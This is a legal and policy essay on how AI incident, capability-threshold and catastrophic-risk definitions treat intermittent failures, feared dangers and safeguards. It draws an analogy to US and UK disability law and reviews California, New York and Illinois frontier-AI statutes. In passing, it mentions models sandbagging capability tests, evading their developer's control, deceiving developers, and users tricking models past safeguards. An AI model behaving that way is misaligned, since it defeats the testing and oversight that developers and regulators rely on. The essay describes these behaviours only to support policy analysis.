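# How to define AI-caused harm and dangerous capability: intermittent failures, perceived risks and the effect of safeguards

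## Harm, capability, risk and threshold: the terms and the three questions

Under laws, company policies and reporting schemes for artificial intelligence, a developer may have to report an "incident", hold back a model that has a "dangerous capability", or publish a plan for "catastrophic risk". Whether a duty applies depends on what these terms cover, and drafters have not all defined them the same way. Each statute, for example, has its own definition of "catastrophic risk". Lawmakers faced similar problems long before AI, in the law on disability, defective products and dangerous workplaces.

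Anyone drafting such a definition faces three questions. The first is whether a failure counts if it happens only some of the time. A language model normally picks each word with some randomness, so it can fail on one run and succeed on the next with the same request. The second is whether a danger counts when people fear it, or merely cannot rule it out. The third is whether to measure the danger with safeguards, the measures that make a model less likely to do damage, switched on or off. The two results may lead to opposite conclusions.

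Suppose a developer tests a model on a dangerous task, such as breaking into a water utility's control system. The model completes the task in 3 of 10 attempts with safeguards off and in 0 of 10 with safeguards on. In a separate test, the safeguards block 99% of harmful requests. No one has been harmed. A critic could call this model dangerous and the developer could call it safe without either being wrong about the facts.

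### Harm, hazard, incident and near miss

Harm is damage that has occurred to people, property, rights or the environment. A hazard is an event or condition that could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet done so. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, based its AI vocabulary on this distinction. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out the definitions, following an OECD review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and legal instruments.

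An "AI incident", in the OECD's sense, is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these harms:

- injury or harm to the health of a person or group;
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of legal obligations that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
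- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An "AI hazard" has the same definition, except that the harm has not happened and the event "could plausibly lead to" an AI incident. The OECD puts no number on "plausibly", so whoever applies the definition has to judge how likely the incident must be.

Perset and Aranda's list of harms includes psychological harm under health, damage to a person's reputation under rights, and financial loss under property. They also allow for harm before anyone uses the system, since a developer may infringe copyright by training a model on proprietary information. A "serious" AI incident involves, for example, a death or serious harm to health or property. The definition includes a "series of events" because small incidents can add up to a serious one. This phrase will matter for minor but recurring failures.

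A near miss is an event that could have led to harm but did not. The OECD classes near misses as hazards, so a driverless car stopping a few centimetres short of a pedestrian falls in the same category as a design flaw that has never come close to hurting anyone. Most people would probably treat the near miss as much better evidence of danger.

Sorting real events into these classes is less precise than the definitions suggest. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the tracker uses language models to label news events as incidents, hazards or neither, and then to label each article about the event separately. If the labels disagree, the event takes the most common one. For example, an event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles are labelled hazards. A label in the tracker is therefore closer to a summary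 of press coverage than to a finding that harm occurred.

Outside the OECD, "incident" often has a broader meaning. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists seven dimensions on which reporting schemes differ, including how far a risk must have materialised before anyone reports it. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) notes that the AI Incidents Database, run by the Responsible AI Collaborative, includes "near harms" as well as harms. It is safest to use plain "incident" for any event that a law or scheme requires or invites people to report, and to keep "AI incident" for the OECD's narrower sense.

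The invented model has therefore caused no AI incident. It might well be an AI hazard, but that depends on whether one considers the model with or without its safeguards, and the OECD's definition of a hazard doesn't specify which.

### Capability and propensity

A capability is what a model can do when someone competently tries to make it do it, while a propensity is what the model tends to do. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) define the terms in much the same way in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*. The two can easily differ. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes an AI system with strong communication skills but little tendency to manipulate, which makes it less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks, so a poor result would not show a lack of skill.

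Researchers also measure capability and propensity differently. In the usual model of capability, each task has a difficulty, and the chance of success rises with the system's ability. But too much of a propensity can hurt performance as well as too little. For example, an investment adviser with too little caution ruins clients, while one with too much never invests their money. Romero and colleagues therefore give each test item a lower and an upper bound, *b<sub>l</sub>* and *b<sub>u</sub>*, on a scale from −3 to +3. A system whose propensity is *θ* should succeed when *b<sub>l</sub>* ≤ *θ* ≤ *b<sub>u</sub>* and fail otherwise, provided nothing else affects the item. Removing the upper bound gives the usual capability model.

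People who test for dangerous capabilities have to infer what a model can do from what it did in tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from an industry body of AI developers, treats this as a practical measurement problem. Developers try to confirm that a low score reflects limited ability rather than refusal or deliberate underperformance, which testers call "sandbagging". To do this, they try to bring out the most a model can do, which is known as elicitation, and sometimes test a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

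In the running example, the result of 3 out of 10 is evidence of capability. The result of 0 out of 10 shows how the model behaves with its safeguards in place, and the model may still be fully able to do the task.

### Safeguards, and risk before and after them

A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or severity of harm. "Mitigation" means the same thing. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, sort safeguards by where they act: on the training data, on the model, on the system around the model, or on the wider ecosystem. The main kinds are these:

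- Data filtering takes dangerous material out of the text from which a model learns.
- Refusal training makes the model decline harmful requests.
- Input and output filters are separate programs that scan requests and answers and block the harmful ones.
- Access limits restrict who can use a model, or its riskier functions.
- Monitoring lets the developer notice misuse and close the accounts behind it.
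- Security measures keep outsiders from stealing the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, because a thief could run the model without any filters.
- Measures in the wider world, such as checks by companies that sell synthetic DNA, make harm harder to cause whatever the model provides.

Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. In safety engineering, inherent risk has long meant the risk before safeguards, and residual risk the risk that remains after them. The invented numbers give a rough idea of the gap. Without safeguards, 3,000 of 10,000 harmful requests would succeed. With safeguards, 100 get through, and if those succeed at the same 30% rate, about 30 of the original 10,000 succeed, or 0.3%. At that rate, ten attempts in a row will all fail about 97% of the time. The tester should therefore have expected 0 successes in 10 attempts, and the test cannot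 rule out a success.

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to some baseline. Calculating it for the invented model would require knowing how often the same attackers would succeed with tools they already have, which the example doesn't include. Choosing the baseline is the hard part. Ziosi and colleagues found developers comparing their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models. If every new model only has to be about as risky as the last one or a rival's, total risk can rise a lot without any single comparison looking alarming. Ziosi and colleagues report that others have called this a "boiling frog" dynamic. A relative standard can be reasonable in itself. European transport regulation, for example, requires that a new system bring no more risk than the existing state of the art. The problem in AI is that the baselines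 keep changing and each company chooses its own.

### Why AI developers use capability thresholds

Many industries set their limits in terms of risk. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects these examples and sketches an AI version, in which the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points.

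AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, which describe abilities that trigger new protections when a model reaches them. One example from the Frontier Model Forum is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That description doesn't include how likely an attack is.

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk. The text of their commitments, quoted in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), allowed them to use model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards already in place or the context of deployment. The developers favoured capabilities mainly because they are easier to measure. A developer can run a model through a set of tests in days or weeks. To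 estimate the risk of an AI-assisted biological attack, someone has to guess how many people would try, how competent they are and what would stop them, with no record of past cases to check the guess against. Raman and colleagues point out that for rare or novel catastrophes, such estimates rest on debatable assumptions and tend to yield a very broad range, when a regulator needs a clear cutoff. Koessler and colleagues add that a risk threshold gives companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates.

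Capability thresholds leave out the likelihood of harm. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies setting these thresholds seemed to consider mostly whether a capability *could* cause large-scale harm. They warned that this can make thresholds too strict, since attackers may lack access to the model or society may have raised its defences. Presumably it can also make them too lenient. The invented model succeeds on 0.3% of harmful requests. If attackers send it 100 requests a year, the expected number of completed tasks is 0.3. If they send 100,000, it is 300. The model's capability is the same in both cases, so a capability threshold does not distinguish between them.

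Capability thresholds have other drawbacks. Companies can unintentionally accept quite different levels of risk from cyber and biological capabilities, because the two thresholds share no unit. Ziosi and colleagues found that capability thresholds were still the usual kind in 2026. They argue that safeguards are harder to justify and calibrate when they are not tied to a concrete accident scenario. They also consider capability thresholds a poor fit for harms that performance tests do not reveal, such as violations of fundamental rights.

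Koessler and colleagues propose a compromise. Companies would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which capabilities would push the risk past that level, and base day-to-day decisions mainly on whether a model has those capabilities. This seems sensible, though it still involves guesswork, at an earlier stage.

### Coverage tests and adequacy tests

A rule about dangerous models usually includes two tests. A coverage test determines whether the rule's duties apply, and an adequacy test determines whether the safeguards are good enough. Koessler and colleagues describe a capability threshold that combines both tests, under which a company may go ahead if the model is below the threshold, or if it is above the threshold and has adequate safety measures.

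The EU's AI Act includes both a coverage test and an adequacy test. It classifies general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (the basic steps of computer arithmetic) as posing "systemic risk", which brings extra duties for their providers. This is a coverage test, and safeguards don't affect the result because it depends only on the amount of computation. The Act also requires the residual risk of high-risk AI systems to be acceptable, which is an adequacy test. The Seoul commitments combine the two tests. They refer to thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated", would be intolerable, so a reader cannot tell whether a well-protected model has crossed the threshold safely or never reached it.

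In the Frontier Model Forum's account, developers specify capabilities that would be intolerable "in the absence of sufficient safeguards", then check whether a model has them. If it does, some company frameworks prescribe a set of safeguards, and others require a second assessment of the overall risk with the safeguards in place.

If coverage depends on how the invented model performs without safeguards, its result of 3 of 10 probably brings it under the rule, and the developer must then show that blocking 99% of harmful requests is enough. If coverage depends on how it performs with safeguards, its result of 0 of 10 may keep it outside the rule, in which case nobody has to check the 99% figure. An adequacy test must be run with safeguards on, because its purpose is to measure how well they work.

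## How disability law treats episodes, appearances and mitigating measures

American judges and lawmakers have already had to answer all three questions about the word "disability". The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA) bans discrimination against disabled people by employers, state and local governments, and businesses open to the public. Someone who sues under it usually has to show first that they have a disability. The case can therefore depend on whether epilepsy counts between seizures, whether a condition counts if an employer mistakenly believes the person has it, and whether diabetes counts while insulin controls it.

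In 1999 the Supreme Court ruled that judges should take treatment into account when deciding whether someone is disabled. Congress overturned that decision in 2008 and wrote rules on episodic and perceived conditions at the same time. Neither the statute nor the judgments are about AI, so they offer only an analogy, but it is useful because both sides gave detailed reasons.

### The definition of disability and the tests that follow it

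The ADA's definition of disability has three parts, which lawyers call "prongs". A person meets the first if they have an impairment that "substantially limits" a major life activity, such as seeing, walking or working. They also qualify if they have a record of such an impairment, or if other people regard them as having one.

Someone who meets the definition of disability can still lose the case. In a dispute about a job, the person must also be "qualified", meaning able to perform the job's essential functions with or without a reasonable accommodation, such as a modified schedule or special equipment. The employer can refuse an accommodation that would cause it undue hardship. It can also reject someone who poses a "direct threat", meaning a significant risk to the health or safety of others that no reasonable accommodation can eliminate. The definition of disability is therefore a coverage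 test, and whether the person can do the job safely is decided later, roughly where an AI law would put its adequacy test.

### Sutton v. United Air Lines

Karen Sutton and Kimberly Hinton, twin sisters with severe short-sightedness, applied to United Air Lines in 1992 to become pilots. Without glasses, each had vision of 20/200 or worse in her right eye, meaning she had to be 20 feet away to see what most people can see from 200, and her left eye was worse. With glasses or contact lenses, both had normal vision. They met the airline's basic requirements for age, education and experience, but United also required uncorrected vision of 20/100 or better. The airline ended their interviews, and they sued.

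In *Sutton v. United Air Lines, Inc.* (1999), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 7–2 for the airline. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote for the majority that judges must decide whether people are disabled with their corrective measures in place. She relied partly on the ADA's use of the present tense. It refers to an impairment that "substantially limits" someone, which she read as excluding one that would limit them only without treatment. She also thought that judging people as if they were untreated would force courts to speculate. Courts would almost certainly have to treat every diabetic as disabled, including those whose illness doesn't affect their daily lives, even though the Act requires them to consider each person individually. They would also have to ignore the side effects of treatment, even severe ones.

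O'Connor's last reason, which she called critical, was Congress's finding in the ADA that some 43 million Americans had disabilities. A count of everyone with a health condition, treated or not, came to more than 160 million, and more than 100 million people needed corrective lenses. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, concurring in *Sutton v. United Air Lines, Inc.*, added that people who have poor eyesight or take daily medication belong to every social and economic class and were not the politically powerless minority that Congress had described.

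The Court's majority tested how much limitation remained after treatment, which is close to what safety engineers mean by residual risk. A person who used a device or took medicine could therefore still have a disability. For example, someone with a prosthetic leg may still be substantially limited in walking.

Justice John Paul Stevens (1999), dissenting in *Sutton v. United Air Lines, Inc.*, thought the majority's worry belonged to a later stage of the case. The ADA would not force United to hire unsafe pilots, because the sisters would still have to prove that they were qualified, and the airline could still defend its eyesight rule as necessary for the job or for safety. The definition of disability only determined whether the sisters got "in the door". If they did not, United would never have to explain its rule, even if it came from irrational fear.

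Stevens had answers to most of the majority's other points. Testing someone's eyesight is just as easy with their glasses off as with them on, and the result is just as individual. Most people who suffer severe side effects from a medicine would also be substantially limited without it. The ADA protects people with a record of a past disability, so on the majority's reading it would protect a person whose deafness doctors had cured, but might not protect a person who still wore a hearing aid. Stevens had more trouble with Congress's figure of 43 million. He accepted that his reading would cover more people, but replied that Congress had not meant the figure as a cap.

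In a separate dissent in *Sutton v. United Air Lines, Inc.*, Justice Stephen Breyer (1999) wrote that a broad definition of disability would cover some people Congress may not have wanted to protect, such as those who wear ordinary glasses, while a narrow one would exclude people Congress certainly did want to protect, such as those who control their epilepsy with medicine. He preferred the broad definition because regulators could correct it later by writing exceptions. This seems right, but it depends on some agency having the power to write them, and the majority thought no agency did.

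The sisters also argued that United, which had refused to hire them because of their eyesight, at least regarded them as disabled. The Court rejected this too. It held that an employer regarded someone as disabled only if it mistakenly believed that they had a substantially limiting impairment. United believed only that the sisters could not do a single job, that of global airline pilot, and they could still work as regional pilots or flying instructors.

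### What happened between 1999 and 2008

Lower courts applied *Sutton* to conditions much more serious than short-sightedness. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the ADA in the workplace, describes several cases in its *Appendix to 29 CFR Part 1630*. One court found that the ADA did not protect a worker who was fired because of clinical depression and had managed it with medication for fifteen years. Another worker, fired because of a hearing impairment, lost the case because a hearing aid helped. In a Texas case, medication had made the plaintiff's seizures less frequent and less intense, and the court decided that he was not disabled, partly because the seizures came only in episodes.

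Two sponsors of the 2008 law called this a "catch-22". An employer could dismiss a person because of a condition, then argue that the person controlled the condition too well to qualify for protection. The Supreme Court had also narrowed the definition of disability in *Toyota v. Williams* (2002), which required an impairment that "prevents or severely restricts" activities of central importance to most people's daily lives.

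Congress rejected both decisions by name in the ADA Amendments Act, which took effect in January 2009. The Act kept the three-pronged definition and added rules for interpreting it. Congress also said that deciding whether someone has a disability "should not demand extensive analysis", so that courts would focus on whether the employer had discriminated.

### The rules since 2008

An impairment that is episodic or in remission now counts as a disability if it "would substantially limit a major life activity when active". The EEOC adds that the active periods may be brief or infrequent. A person with post-traumatic stress disorder qualifies because flashbacks substantially limit their thinking, however far apart the flashbacks are. The same applies to epilepsy, asthma, multiple sclerosis and cancer in remission.

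The rule still requires an underlying impairment. A single short illness typically doesn't qualify unless it is severe enough, although the law sets no minimum duration. According to the EEOC's *Regulations To Implement the Equal Employment Provisions* (2011), employer groups asked how to tell an episodic condition from one that might or might not flare up again. The agency pointed to evidence such as the expected course of the disorder without treatment but declined to be more specific, so it is still hard to classify an employee who has had one episode and may never have another.

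Congress adopted the rule on treatment that the *Sutton* majority had rejected. Courts must decide whether an impairment is substantially limiting "without regard to the ameliorative effects of mitigating measures". The statute lists medication, prosthetic limbs, hearing aids, assistive technology and reasonable accommodations among these measures. It also lists "learned behavioral or adaptive neurological modifications", so it treats a person who has learned to work around a condition the same way as one who takes medication for it.

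Courts disregard only the benefits of treatment. They may still count its side effects and burdens, which addresses O'Connor's worry about them. It makes no difference whether the person actually uses the treatment. Courts can infer what the condition would be like without it from the person's life before treatment, the usual course of the disorder or other reliable information. Someone who started taking blood-pressure medication before noticing any symptoms can still have a disability, if stopping the medication would now substantially limit their circulatory system. The majority in *Sutton* refused to consider this sort of hypothetical.

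The one exception is that courts do count the benefits of "ordinary eyeglasses or contact lenses", which the statute defines as lenses "intended to fully correct visual acuity or eliminate refractive error". Magnifiers and other low-vision devices don't qualify, because they only enhance an image. During the EEOC's rulemaking, one commenter suggested that "ordinary" should mean any glasses available from a walk-in shop, but the EEOC replied that the distinction depends on how lenses work, not on how they look or where people buy them. The sponsors made the exception because they thought needing ordinary glasses was not, by itself, significant enough to warrant protection.

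Sutton and Hinton would therefore probably still have no actual disability today. But Congress now requires an employer that sets a standard for uncorrected vision to show that the standard is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Anyone the standard harms can challenge it, whether or not they are disabled, so United would have to justify its 20/100 rule, as Stevens wanted.

Congress also rewrote the "regarded as" prong. A person now has to show only that an employer took a forbidden action against them, such as firing them, because of a real or perceived impairment. They don't have to show that the impairment limits them or that the employer believed it did. According to an EEOC fact sheet, the focus is on how the employer treated the person, so a belief that the employer never acts on isn't enough.

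This prong does not cover impairments that are "transitory and minor". An impairment is "transitory" if it lasts, or is expected to last, six months or less. The statute does not define "minor", and the EEOC had trouble illustrating it. Its draft rules used the examples of a broken leg that heals normally and a sprained wrist that keeps someone from typing for three weeks. Commenters objected that these injuries were transitory but hardly minor, and the agency removed the examples.

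The employer has to prove that the impairment is both transitory and minor, and the test is objective. An employer that fires someone with bipolar disorder cannot defend itself by showing that it sincerely believed the disorder was transitory and minor. The EEOC also gives the example of an employer that acts against a worker with a small hand wound because it believes the wound is a symptom of HIV. The defense fails even though the wound is transitory and minor, because the test applies to the condition the employer perceived, which was HIV.

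The "regarded as" prong is broad but gives weaker rights. A person who qualifies only under this prong can challenge a dismissal or a refusal to hire but cannot demand a reasonable accommodation. The Department of Justice's *Amendment of Americans With Disabilities Act Title II and Title III Regulations* (2016) applies the same limit to state and local governments and to businesses open to the public, which do not have to make "reasonable modifications" to their services for such a person.

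### Where treatment counts after all

Disability law excludes the benefits of treatment when defining who has a disability. But the EEOC says both the good and bad effects of mitigating measures may matter when deciding whether someone is qualified, needs an accommodation or poses a direct threat.

Suppose a woman with epilepsy applies for a job driving a delivery van, and medication has prevented her seizures for years. She has a disability, because a seizure would substantially limit her. But the medication counts in her favour when the employer considers whether she would endanger other people. The Congressional Research Service's *The ADA Amendments Act Definition of Disability* (2011) notes that the EEOC would not let an employer require her to take it. If she has stopped taking it, though, the employer may count that against her when judging whether she can do the job safely.

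So the driver has a disability because of how her condition affects her without treatment, but she may still get the job if treatment controls it well enough. These two conclusions are consistent because having a disability means only that the employer needs a good reason to reject her.

### The UK's rules and the meaning of "likely"

British law reaches similar results but relies more on prediction. Under the Equality Act 2010, a disability is an impairment with a substantial and long-term adverse effect on a person's ability to carry out normal day-to-day activities. "Long-term" means that the effect has lasted at least 12 months, or is likely to last that long or for the rest of the person's life. Under Schedule 1 of the Act, courts treat a substantial effect that has stopped as continuing if it is likely to recur. If the person is receiving treatment, courts consider whether the impairment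 would be likely to have a substantial effect without it. As in the United States, this treatment rule excludes eyesight that glasses or contact lenses can correct.

Much then depends on the word "likely". The House of Lords, the UK's highest court at the time, interpreted it in *SCA Packaging v Boyle* (2009), a Northern Ireland case under an earlier statute with similar wording. Elizabeth Boyle had a history of nodules on her vocal cords and followed a strict routine of resting her voice to stop them returning. The judges held that "likely" meant "could well happen", a lower standard than "more probable than not".

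If doctors put the chance of a relapse without treatment at 30%, most people would agree that a relapse could well happen, but it is not more probable than not. The American rule on episodes does not require this estimate, because a court only has to consider how bad the condition is when active. If an AI law uses "likely" without defining it, courts will have to decide whether a 30% chance is enough or whether the chance must exceed 50%.

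### How far the comparison with AI goes

The order of the ADA's tests is the part of the law that transfers best to AI. An AI law that followed it would use the test without safeguards to decide whether the invented model is covered, and count the safeguards afterwards. The ADA's "direct threat" test is especially relevant because it deals with danger to other people, as AI laws do. It is a test of residual risk, because the employer has to consider whether an accommodation would remove the danger. The ADA therefore doesn't support ignoring an AI model's safeguards at every stage, or using good safeguards to exempt a model from the start.

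The ADA's list of mitigating measures also fits AI safeguards surprisingly well. An output filter resembles a worn device. Refusal training resembles a learned behavioural modification, since the model keeps the ability but has learned not to use it. The ADA disregards both kinds of measure when deciding whether a person is covered. Data filtering is harder to classify, because a model that never learned something has no hidden ability to restore. The closest medical equivalent is probably surgery that permanently removes a condition. The EEOC first proposed to treat surgery as a mitigating measure unless it permanently eliminated the impairment. After commenters asked for several incompatible changes, it dropped the example and left the question to be decided case by case. Drafters of AI definitions would face the same problem whenever a developer claims to have removed a capability and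 a tester suspects it is only hidden.

The biggest difference is that classifying someone as disabled protects that person, while classifying a model as dangerous imposes duties on its developer. Much of the outrage at *Sutton* arose because people lost their rights by looking after their health. A developer whose safeguards take its model outside a rule loses nothing, and some would say it has earned the exemption, so the catch-22 argument doesn't apply to AI.

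The AI developer's nearest counterpart in the ADA is the employer, which also has duties for other people's benefit. Whether an employer has those duties depends mainly on how many staff it has. It must have at least 15 employees on each working day in 20 or more weeks of the year. This test is much more like the EU's computing threshold than like the definition of disability.

Stevens's argument that coverage determines whether a standard must be defended also applies to AI rules, because it doesn't depend on sympathy for whoever is being classified. United didn't have to defend its eyesight standard because the plaintiffs fell outside the statute, and a developer whose model falls outside a rule likewise doesn't have to defend its safeguards.

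His argument assumes that coverage imposes only a small burden. He wrote that it brought "nothing more than basic protection" against irrational discrimination. Official estimates of the cost of the 2008 changes were fairly low for a country the size of the United States. The EEOC put the cost to employers at $60 million to $183 million a year, and the Department of Justice expected its own rules, which mostly meant extra time in exams, to cost $31 million to $47 million in the first year. A broad definition in an AI law would be similarly easy to defend if coverage brought only a duty to test and report, but much harder if it prevented the developer from releasing the model.

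The "regarded as" rule transfers badly to AI. In disability law, it protects a person from others who act on their fear of that person's condition. Treating an AI model as dangerous because tests cannot rule out the danger does almost the reverse, since it makes fear a reason to impose restrictions. A drafter could still borrow the idea that the easiest prong to satisfy should bring the lightest consequences. For example, a suspected danger might require more testing, but not everything a demonstrated danger would.

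The rule on episodes has a narrower problem when applied to AI, because it ignores how often failures happen. The ADA can ignore frequency partly because it deals with one person, whose seizures are serious for them whether they come weekly or yearly. But a developer may run the same model millions of times, so a failure in 1 run out of 10 would cause far more harm than a failure in 1 run out of 10 million. Judging a model "when active" might make sense for deciding whether to examine it more closely, but deciding how worried to be also requires knowing how often it fails.

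Developers may well want an exception like the one for glasses, covering safeguards so routine that counting them from the start does no damage. The ADA sets a strict standard for this. Ordinary lenses are meant to correct the problem fully, and one appeals court that Stevens quoted would have considered an exception only for a simple, cheap remedy giving "total and relatively permanent control of all symptoms". A filter that misses 1% of harmful requests falls far short of that. The sponsors also justified the exception on the grounds that needing glasses is a minor matter, and that reason would not cover even a perfect filter if the danger is as serious as breaking into a water utility's control system.

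## What AI laws count as harm, and what causal link they require

The ADA protects people based on their condition but imposes duties on employers based on their size. American AI laws also assign duties mainly by size. A "frontier" model is one whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the heaviest duties fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, even if their models are harmless.

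Definitions of harm matter at a later stage. The definition of "catastrophic risk" determines which dangers a large developer must assess and cover in its published safety plan. The definition of "critical safety incident" determines which events any frontier developer must report to the government. Large developers can leave other dangers out of their plans, and frontier developers don't have to report other events unless another law requires it.

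Three states have enacted such laws. California came first, with *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, whose text is in AGORA, a database of AI legislation. New York passed its RAISE Act in 2025 and replaced most of it in March 2026 with the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Representative Jay Obernolte has proposed a federal version, H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill's text dates from July 2026.

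### What counts as a catastrophic risk

In SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to harm on a large scale. The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. It must also arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

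- provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that is already public, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

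New York and Illinois use almost the same words. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to the other two. But lawyers' summaries of the New York law differ on loss of control. According to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), evading control counts only if the model does so in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". That condition would make the definition of catastrophic risk circular.

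The condition does not appear in the bill's text. PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* (2026), a legislation tracker page, shows that the governor signed the bill on 27 March 2026 and lists only one version of its text. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* also treats the two states' definitions as the same. Wiley's extra words appear in a separate clause of the New York law about models that deceive their developers, so the firm probably merged the two clauses by mistake.

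The definition sets a high threshold for severity. It counts deaths and serious injuries together, so an attack that killed 30 people and seriously injured 25 would presumably qualify, while one that killed 50 and injured nobody else would fall one person short. The definition excludes many kinds of harm on the OECD's list, such as breaches of privacy, discrimination and damage to reputation, however many people they affect.

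The $1 billion property threshold in SB 53 and SB 315 could cover falls in a company's share price, because both define property as "tangible or intangible". If an AI-run cyberattack on a large bank did $100 million of damage but reduced its market value by $5 billion, a lawyer could argue that the loss exceeded the threshold. The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the companion to the Senate bill, rules out this argument by excluding losses in the value of equity. The FRONTIER bill has a similar clause.

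Even a large enough disaster falls outside the state definitions if it happens in a way they don't cover. Suppose a criminal gets the invented model from earlier to break into a water utility's control system, directs it through each step of the attack and poisons a city's water. The model did not help with a chemical weapon, unless a court considers the water supply to be one. It also did not act without human oversight, because the criminal supervised it, and it did what its user wanted. The best remaining argument is that a model has "evaded the control" of its developer when a user tricks it into bypassing its safeguards, but that stretches the words. If that argument fails, the risk of this attack is not a catastrophic risk under the California, New York or Illinois definitions, even if the attack could kill thousands.

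The FRONTIER bill would close most of this gap by adding "cyber weapon" to the list of weapons. The bill doesn't define the term, so courts would have to decide whether it covers a model guiding someone through an intrusion or only software built to do damage. Even so, the bill clearly extends to human criminals who get help from an AI model, while the state laws cover them only for the four older kinds of weapon.

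### How much the model must contribute

None of these laws defines "materially contribute". The phrase clearly excludes trivial contributions and doesn't require the model to be the only cause. Cases in between are harder to judge, since nearly every large AI-assisted disaster would also involve a human attacker, a victim with weak defences and a lot of ordinary software.

Courts often use a "but-for" test, under which something caused a harm if the harm would probably not have happened without it. Suppose a model raises a group's chance of carrying out a successful attack from 10% to 30%. If the attack succeeds, the chance that it would have failed without the model is about 20 in 30, or 67%, assuming the model never causes an attack to fail. The model therefore passes the test. If the model had raised the chance from 40% to 42%, the figure would be 2 in 42, or about 5%, and the model would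 fail the test, even though 2 percentage points would be a lot of extra risk if the attack could kill a million people.

"Materially contribute" could cover more cases. In the British case *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a steel worker had breathed harmful dust from two sources at work, and his employer was at fault for only one. The House of Lords held the employer liable because that source had contributed more than negligibly to his illness. No AI statute refers to the case, and American courts don't have to follow it. But if they read the phrase the same way, a model that did a modest share of the planning for an attack would probably meet the test, even if the attackers could have managed without it.

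The definition requires harm to be causally linked to what the developer does with the model, including its "storage", not just to the model itself. If a developer stores its model's weights carelessly and a thief uses them to build a weapon, the storage has arguably contributed to the harm, even though the developer never sold the model to anyone.

The exclusion for other software has less effect than it seems to. AI agents, models that carry out tasks by using other programs, always work in combination with software such as web browsers and code editors, but a developer can rely on the exclusion only if it shows that the model's own contribution was immaterial. In that case, the main definition would probably not have applied anyway.

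New York's RAISE Act also lets a large developer argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for the harm. That argument may rarely come up, because victims can't sue under the Act. The state can seek penalties when a developer fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own safety plan. The Act's wording on causation therefore mostly determines what a developer has to study and report, rather than who pays for the damage.

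A strict causal test could delay incident reports, since an investigation into the cause of a disaster can take months. New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER bill address this by requiring a report within 72 hours of the developer knowing enough for a "reasonable belief" that a critical safety incident has occurred. California allows 15 days from "discovering" the incident, which leaves the developer more room to argue that it was still investigating.

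### Information that is already public

The exclusion for public information covers any model output that people can already get in "substantially similar form" from "a source other than a foundation model". Foundation models are broad, general-purpose models, and they include frontier models. The exclusion is a marginal-risk rule with a baseline set by law, whereas companies have chosen their own baselines and changed them over time.

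Without the last few words of the exclusion, a developer could point out that a rival's chatbot already gives the same dangerous advice, and the rival could say the same about the developer. The law would then have the same "boiling frog" problem as the companies' own baselines. Under the state laws, information counts as public only if it is available from sources such as books, papers and websites.

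The scope of the exclusion depends largely on the phrase "substantially similar form". The exclusion applies if a model recites a procedure from a chemistry textbook. If the model assembles the procedure from facts scattered across 40 papers, each fact is public but the finished procedure is not. It is less clear whether the exclusion applies when a model helps someone find out why a reaction keeps failing. The facts in each answer might be in a textbook, but someone who could look them up and apply them would not need the help. Because the exclusion covers only "information", a court could reasonably hold that such troubleshooting is assistance and falls outside it.

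The FRONTIER bill keeps the exclusion but changes the weapons clause to cover "assistance that is not publicly available" instead of "expert-level assistance". Under the new wording, help below expert level would count if nobody could get it elsewhere. But the clause doesn't rule out comparisons with other foundation models, as the exclusion was meant to do. A developer could argue that its model's help is publicly available because people can get the same help from another company's model. Adding "from a source other than a foundation model" to the clause would fix this.

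### What a developer has to report

The laws list four kinds of critical safety incident. The state laws require death or bodily injury for two of them, but the FRONTIER bill does not.

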